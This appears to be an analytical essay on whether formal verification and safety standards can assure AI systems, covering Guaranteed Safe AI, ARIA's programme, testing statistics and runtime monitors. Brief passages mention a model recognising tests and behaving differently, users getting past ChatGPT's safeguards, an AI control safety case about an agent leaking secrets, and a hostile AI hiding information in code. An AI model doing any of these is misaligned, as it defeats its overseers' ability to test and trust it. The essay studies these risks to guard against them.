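A sound procedure is hard to find for practical reasons. A network with inputs of limited size and precision has finitely many possible inputs, so the halting problem is no obstacle, but there are astronomically many of them. In the work that Khlaaf and Ryan surveyed, one prover had handled fewer than a dozen hidden neurons, and a later one had handled several hundred. Better algorithms can raise these limits.

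Large neural models fall short most clearly on specification. To prove that a car using a vision network brakes whenever there is a pedestrian ahead, someone would have to state which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian, including one in rain, in a wheelchair or half hidden behind a van. Nobody can write that definition, which is why engineers train a network for the task. For a chatbot, the specification would have to define a harmful answer in every language and context. Khlaaf and Ryan make a similar point when they write that the specifications of perception systems are not bounded and don't lend themselves to formal constraints.

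The lack of an operational design domain also affects M. Safety depends on the surroundings, so a safety proof needs a model of both the network and the road, patient or factory around it. For a general-purpose AI model, nobody has said which surroundings to include.

On this reading, the argument does not apply to a network with a full specification, such as the one for ACAS Xu, because size and training are not the real obstacle. Partial specifications are also possible. "The system never prescribes more than 50 milligrams" is easy to state, even if "the system prescribes the right dose" is not. But a few lines of ordinary code could enforce that limit, whatever the network does.

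### What the standards require

Safety-critical standards don't require formal proof, so this alone doesn't settle whether large neural models meet them. Khlaaf has led audits against two of the main standards, according to her AI Now Institute biography, and proof is optional in both.

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a safety function that operates continuously, SIL 4 covers dangerous failure rates from one per billion hours up to, but not including, one per 100 million hours. The 2010 edition grades software techniques for each level. Formal proof has no recommendation either way at SIL 1, is "recommended" at SIL 2 and SIL 3, and is "highly recommended" at SIL 4. A developer may leave out a highly recommended technique but must justify the decision to the assessor.

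DO-178C covers software in civil aircraft. Level A, the strictest of its five levels, has 71 objectives and applies to software whose failure could contribute to a catastrophe, such as the loss of the aircraft. Developers must trace every requirement down to the code and every piece of code back to a requirement. Their tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the decision's outcome by itself. An optional supplement, DO-333, allows developers to replace some reviews and tests with formal methods, provided the methods are sound.

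Most certified software has no formal proof behind it, so an AI system doesn't fall short of these standards merely because it lacks one. The more serious difficulty is that it also lacks the evidence ordinary software does have. A reviewer can trace line 212 of a flight-control program to the requirement that explains why it exists, but can't do this for one of a network's billions of numbers. Test coverage also stops being informative, because the code that runs a network consists largely of multiplications and additions, with few decisions. A handful of tests can exercise nearly all of that code while revealing almost nothing about what the network has learned.

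Khlaaf's case is therefore strongest at the top levels of these standards. The requirements are much lighter at the lowest levels, so the standards alone don't support a claim as broad as "unsuitable for safety-critical applications".

### Three billion hours

Without proof or traceable code, a developer might hope to rely on testing. For failures that would be catastrophic, aviation regulators look for a probability of around one in a billion per flight hour. Suppose a system fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for T hours without failing is

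P(no failure) = e^(−λT)

To have 95% confidence that the failure rate λ is below one per billion hours, the tester needs to run the system without failure for a time T, chosen so that a system with exactly that rate would have only a 5% chance of passing. T is ln(20)/λ, which is about 3 billion hours. One machine would need about 340,000 years to complete the test, and ten thousand machines running in parallel would need 34 years. A single failure during the test would raise the total to about 4.7 billion hours.

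A popular AI product can accumulate operating hours much faster than an aircraft. A million copies in constant use would reach 3 billion hours in about four months. But those hours count as evidence only if the model stays the same throughout, someone notices every failure, and the use resembles the one that needs assurance. Millions of hours of homework help, for example, would not be evidence that a model can safely control a reactor.

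Benchmark results provide little evidence by comparison. IEC 61508 sets separate targets for safety functions that act only on demand, such as an emergency shutdown. Their probability of failing when needed must be below 1 in 10 for SIL 1, 1 in 100 for SIL 2, 1 in 1,000 for SIL 3 and 1 in 10,000 for SIL 4. By the same reasoning as before, showing this takes about 30, 300, 3,000 and 30,000 demands without a failure. A perfect score on a 1,000-question benchmark shows an error rate below 0.3%, which meets the SIL 2 figure. With ten mistakes, a score of 99%, the bound rises to about 1.7%, which meets only the SIL 1 figure. Both results assume that the questions are a random sample of what the system will face in service, and nobody can draw such a sample without an operational design domain.

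The calculation applies to all software, so it isn't an argument against neural networks in particular. It explains why standards for conventional programs emphasize how people write and check the code. AI developers still have to find comparable evidence.

The network alone may not need to reach a failure rate of one in a billion hours. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend adding a separate monitor that watches the vehicle and its surroundings, to reduce reliance on the learned component. Suppose the network makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours and the monitor misses one such error in 100,000. If the two fail independently, the combined rate is one in a billion hours, and testers could check them separately with about 30,000 hours of driving and 300,000 trials of the monitor. But fog might make both fail at once, and the TIGARS recommendations warn against assuming independence.

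## Rival views: proofs for AI systems, or assurance without proof

Other researchers start from the same difficulties as Khlaaf but draw different conclusions. Some hold that developers can still have proofs if they prove properties of the system around a neural network rather than the network itself. Others think proof is the wrong thing to ask for, because engineers can justify their confidence with other evidence.

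### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, make the best-known case for proof. They agree with Khlaaf on a good deal. They want AI in critical uses to meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear plants, they think tests alone can't show that it does, and they cite her work when they argue that developers owe the public a positive safety case. Their proposal has three parts:

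- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification, relative to the world model

These are the model M, the specification φ and the sound procedure of any formal verification, except that M now has to cover the software's surroundings as well as the software. The guarantee can also be weaker than a yes or no, such as a proof that the probability of some harm is at most 1%.

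According to Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), the world model only has to include everything that could really happen, and it may also include things that couldn't. T2 models the heap on the same principle.

Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, also describes a design that requires no knowledge of the AI. Suppose an AI controls the heater of a chemical tank that must never exceed 100 degrees. Engineers know that no command can warm the tank by more than 5 degrees in a minute, and that once a simple backup controller switches the heater off, the tank warms by at most 5 more degrees and then cools. A checker lets the AI act for the next minute only if the tank is at 90 degrees or below, and otherwise hands control to the backup. The tank can therefore reach at most 95 degrees under the AI and 100 after the backup takes over. The limit holds whatever the AI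 does, as long as both 5-degree figures are right and the thermometer and the switch work.

A design or a piece of code needs a different safeguard, because a hostile AI could hide something in it. Ammann would require a proof that the solution is correct and that no other solution is. The AI could then only give that solution or refuse, which conveys at most one bit of information. If 1,000 solutions were acceptable, the choice among them could convey about ten bits. On The Cognitive Revolution's 2026 podcast *Alignment with Awakening*, Dalrymple estimated that tasks people could specify this tightly generate 5 to 12% of GDP. Some of these tasks would need about fifty tie-breaking rules to leave only one correct answer.

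The British research agency ARIA has put £59 million into a programme on these ideas, Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple directed until Ammann took over in 2026. The original aim was to show AI working under mathematical guarantees in critical industries, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind such checks. In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the strand that would have trained specialised models. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models were acquiring the same skills anyway. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* (2026) that the £18 million set aside for the cancelled strand went to verification tools, and that timely international agreement has become "less likely". The programme, which ends in 2027, now concentrates on cybersecurity. ARIA also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems, according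 to its *Safeguarded AI* page.

Dalrymple still thinks the approach is technically feasible, but too late to be the main defence against dangerous AI. He attributes the change of plan to politics and timing, so it doesn't refute the idea. But the dropped round would have tested the approach outside software, where people doubt it most, and in mid-2026 he said there were no world-modelling tools that anyone could try.

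### What provers can establish about a network

Provers for neural networks mostly work by tracking ranges of possible values. Suppose the inputs x and y both lie between 0 and 1, and a neuron computes 2x − y but outputs 0 if the result is negative. Its output must lie between 0 and 2. The prover passes such ranges from layer to layer until it has one for the final output. The ranges tend to become too wide because they don't record how quantities depend on one another. For example, x − x is always 0, but subtracting the range of x from itself gives a range from −1 to 1. When the final range is too wide to settle the question, the prover splits the problem into cases, and the number of cases can grow exponentially.

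The provers that Khlaaf and Philippa Ryan surveyed in 2020 could handle several hundred neurons at most. By 2024 the leading tool, α,β-CROWN, could handle image networks with millions of parameters. But the property being proved is still typically pointwise robustness, which Khlaaf and Ryan found of little use for assurance. Provers can also establish limits on the output of small controllers such as ACAS Xu.

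The two camps largely agree that formal verification tools cannot yet handle large language models. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too big for them. Ammann says Guaranteed Safe AI does not seek guarantees about such models. Hatfield-Dodds adds that a proof that treats a network's rounded numbers as exact real numbers is irrelevant to the network that actually runs.

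Tegmark's talk *Provably Safe AI* describes a way round the problem. His group trained a small network to add numbers, automatically extracted its method as Python code, and proved that the code adds any numbers correctly. The proof is about the code, so the safe course is to run the code instead of the network. This suits tasks that have a short algorithm, but nobody has found one for recognising a pedestrian.

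Several researchers who worked on provers like T2 now work on such problems. Alessandro Abate and Mirco Giacobbe, who published a faster CTL* method in 2025, both lead teams listed in ARIA's *Funded projects*. One idea in the ARIA programme is to train a small network as a certificate, a function whose value changes in a required way at every step of the system. It serves the same purpose as a ranking function in a termination proof. A certificate may be hard to find, but it is much easier to check.

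### Cook's checks at Amazon

Byron Cook, Khlaaf's co-author on T2, founded Amazon's automated reasoning group more than a decade ago, according to Software Engineering Daily (2026). In All Things Distributed's *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust in AI* (2026), he says his team has spent ten years on proofs about Amazon's cryptography, its networking protocols and the software that interprets its access rules. These proofs now let Amazon use AI coding agents with more confidence. An agent may write the code in any way, as long as a prover then checks the result.

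Amazon also sells a service that translates a company's policy and a language model's answer into formal logic, then checks whether the two agree. If the policy grants parental leave after twelve months and a chatbot promises it to an employee of eight months, the check finds a contradiction. daily.dev's summary of the Cook interview gives an accuracy of "up to 99%". Logical deduction doesn't have an error rate, so the remaining mistakes presumably come from translating ordinary language into logic. The check also can't catch a harmful answer that breaks none of the written rules.

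### The critics and Ammann's reply

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that proofs apply to symbols and not to the world. Engineers used a prover on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The proof ruled out certain bugs, but it didn't cover a broken transistor or the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis that Dickson cites attributes only about 20% of the risk to software. Hatfield-Dodds similarly argues that using a world model only moves the difficulty, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality, and that the time would be better spent asking directly what could go wrong.

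Ammann replies that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that in hers they are at least written down where others can check them. She would also add a monitor that compares the world model's predictions with what happens and switches to a backup when they diverge. She accepts that the approach doesn't suit chatbots, or problems that depend on what individual people do. She recommends it for power grids, supply chains and other fields with well-established science.

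An unsigned comment under her post, apparently by Hatfield-Dodds, calls the programme "vaporware" and objects that a monitor would be pointless if there were a real guarantee. This objection is weak because the guarantee depends on the world model being right, which is what the monitor checks. The comment's better point is that advocates cite the dangers of general AI to show that the work matters, but cite narrow, well-understood fields to show that it can be done.

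The two sides in the dispute over DNA synthesis machines are partly arguing about different specifications. Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds both assume that the proof must show a DNA sequence is harmless to humans. Dickson notes that in 2022 researchers could simulate one very simple cell for 20 minutes, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the proposal, answers in a comment on Ammann's post that the machine would only have to refuse any sequence missing from an approved list. That is easy to specify, but the proof would not show whether the list is safe, which a board of biologists would have to judge. Ammann suggests testing whether any of a virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell. This would wrongly block some gene therapies, which she accepts. It would also miss a danger Dickson raised, that someone could insert harmful DNA into cells with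 gene-editing tools.

### Assurance without proof

Dickson compares AI with structural engineering, where engineers estimate by calculation how likely a bridge is to fail but don't prove that it will stand. Dalrymple and colleagues note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. This example supports their case for theory over trial and error, but it also supports Dickson's view, because the improvement came without proofs about particular bridges.

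Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby have worked out the position in more detail. Neither is hostile to proof. Bloomfield was the first author of the reports on autonomous vehicles that Khlaaf co-wrote, and Rushby has spent much of his career on formal methods. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025), they recommend assurance cases, in which proof is one possible kind of evidence and the writer must look for defeaters, or reasons the argument might fail. They worry that AI developers draw the boundary of the system too narrowly, say too little about which risks are tolerable, and lack theories connecting their evidence to how the system will behave. In an earlier paper, *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), they write that engineers need a nearly complete understanding of a critical component and can't have it for machine learning. This is close to Khlaaf's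 diagnosis, but they treat it as a reason to design the system differently, by surrounding the learned part with simpler systems that guard against its errors.

Other researchers have drafted safety cases for language models. *A Sketch of an AI Control Safety Case* (Korbak and colleagues, 2025) considers an AI agent that works inside an AI company and might leak its secrets. Testers try to make the model leak data past the company's safeguards. The developer must then argue that the testers brought out the model's full ability to leak data, that the safeguards work as well in daily use as in the test, and that the estimate of the remaining risk is conservative.

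This meets several of Khlaaf's demands, since it covers one hazard in one setting and specifies what would count against each claim. Its weak point is inferring from tests how a model will behave in use. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a model might recognise a test and behave differently in it. They also note that users got round ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, although OpenAI had evaluated it for months.

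### Labour or specification

If proofs are rare mainly because they take so much work, AI should soon make them common. The work required has been falling for some time. In a reply to the critics, Ammann notes that language models trained with feedback from a proof checker raised the success rate on miniF2F, a benchmark of formally stated mathematics problems, from 26% to 63% in a year. Later in 2025, Hubert and colleagues published *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* in *Nature*.

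In mathematics, though, people can usually write down exactly what they want proved. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. No one has an equally exact statement of "the car brakes whenever there is a pedestrian ahead", and proving it would also require a model of the road, which a theorem about numbers doesn't need. Progress in mathematics is therefore good evidence that proving things is becoming less laborious, but almost no evidence about specifications for the physical world.

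The supporters of proof largely concede this. In a 2026 plan for the ARIA programme, Ammann expects that as proofs take less work to produce, trust will depend on specifications and assumptions, which people will have to check carefully. Cook also ranks writing specifications first among the remaining problems, according to sysdesign-wiki's summary of his interview (2026). His next worry is that groups find it hard to agree on rules and what they mean, which a better prover can't fix.

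Ammann and Dickson disagree about whether AI can help people write specifications. Ammann thinks it can, by suggesting parts of a model and finding cases where a draft rule has unwanted consequences. Dickson expects AI to help with proving well before it helps with modelling, and to be too late for the serious threats. Evidence could settle this. Khlaaf's case would lose its strongest part if independent engineers accepted a formal specification of a perception task and determined attempts to find counterexamples failed. The ARIA programme's supporters should conclude that she and Dickson were right about the obstacle of writing specifications if the programme ends in 2027 with agents that can prove almost any theorem they are given, and with verified firewalls and operating systems, but with no accepted specification of anything physical.

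### A safe system around an unverified model

The tank example shows that a system can be proved safe even if no one understands the AI inside it. Khlaaf's work allows for this, since the 2020 reports she co-wrote recommended separate monitors for autonomous vehicles.

The idea is limited by what the monitor has to detect. A thermometer can measure a tank's temperature directly, but a monitor that stops a car from hitting pedestrians has to find them, and Bloomfield and Rushby point out that monitors for such systems often need machine learning to perceive their surroundings. The proof then depends on a second unverified network. Radar and laser sensors help because they can detect solid objects without identifying them, but a car that stops for every solid object will also stop for a drifting plastic bag. A chatbot's monitor would have to recognise harmful text, and Ammann doesn't claim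 that anyone can specify what makes text harmful.

So far, the best evidence comes from ordinary software. In HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real machines, including a helicopter, but those components did not have to contain a large neural model. A convincing demonstration would put a powerful, untrusted model in control of something like part of a power grid, publish the world model and the proof, and let outsiders try to cause harm. If they failed over a long period, Hatfield-Dodds would have the demonstration project he has asked for, and Khlaaf would have good reason to accept large models in that role. Supporters of Guaranteed Safe AI should lose confidence if such systems repeatedly caused harm through events that their world models had ruled out and that the monitors noticed too late.

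### Operating records

The case for replacing proof with experience is strongest for self-driving cars. They have one task and stated conditions of use, and people usually notice when they crash. Suppose a fleet covers 300 million miles without drivers and is in 80% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Injury crashes are common enough that a difference this large would be real evidence, and no proof about the cars' networks could have established that difference.

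The same record would provide much weaker evidence about deaths. Americans die on the roads at a rate of a little over one per 100 million miles, so 300 million miles of human driving would typically involve three or four deaths. If the fleet had half the human death rate, it would typically need to drive about a billion miles to show with 95% confidence that it was safer than human drivers. Aviation's target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours would take far more driving to demonstrate. At an average of 25 miles an hour, 300 million miles is 12 million hours, less than half of one per cent of the 3 billion failure-free hours needed. Human drivers, with one death in roughly 3 million hours, miss that target by a factor of about 300. Whether such a record is good enough therefore depends on whether a car should be as safe as an airliner or only safer than the driver it replaces.

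Road conditions can also change after the cars have built up their record. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that people may drive more aggressively around autonomous cars once they get used to them, so the old figures might no longer hold. An average can also hide a systematic failure. If every car in the fleet misreads the same rare layout of roadworks, the fault won't show up in millions of ordinary miles.

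The injury rate is still lower despite this. A fleet can be much safer than human drivers overall and still have a dangerous flaw. Once the flaw is known, the operator can keep the cars off the affected roads while engineers fix it. With a reactor's shutdown system, however, the first failure may cause harm before the operators can learn from it.

Khlaaf would find it hard to dismiss a billion miles on largely unchanged software as evidence for that use, if deaths were counted independently and results for freeways and roadworks were reported separately. People who rely on operating records should reconsider if a fleet with an excellent record began injuring people after a routine update, because the earlier miles would have been poor evidence about the updated software.
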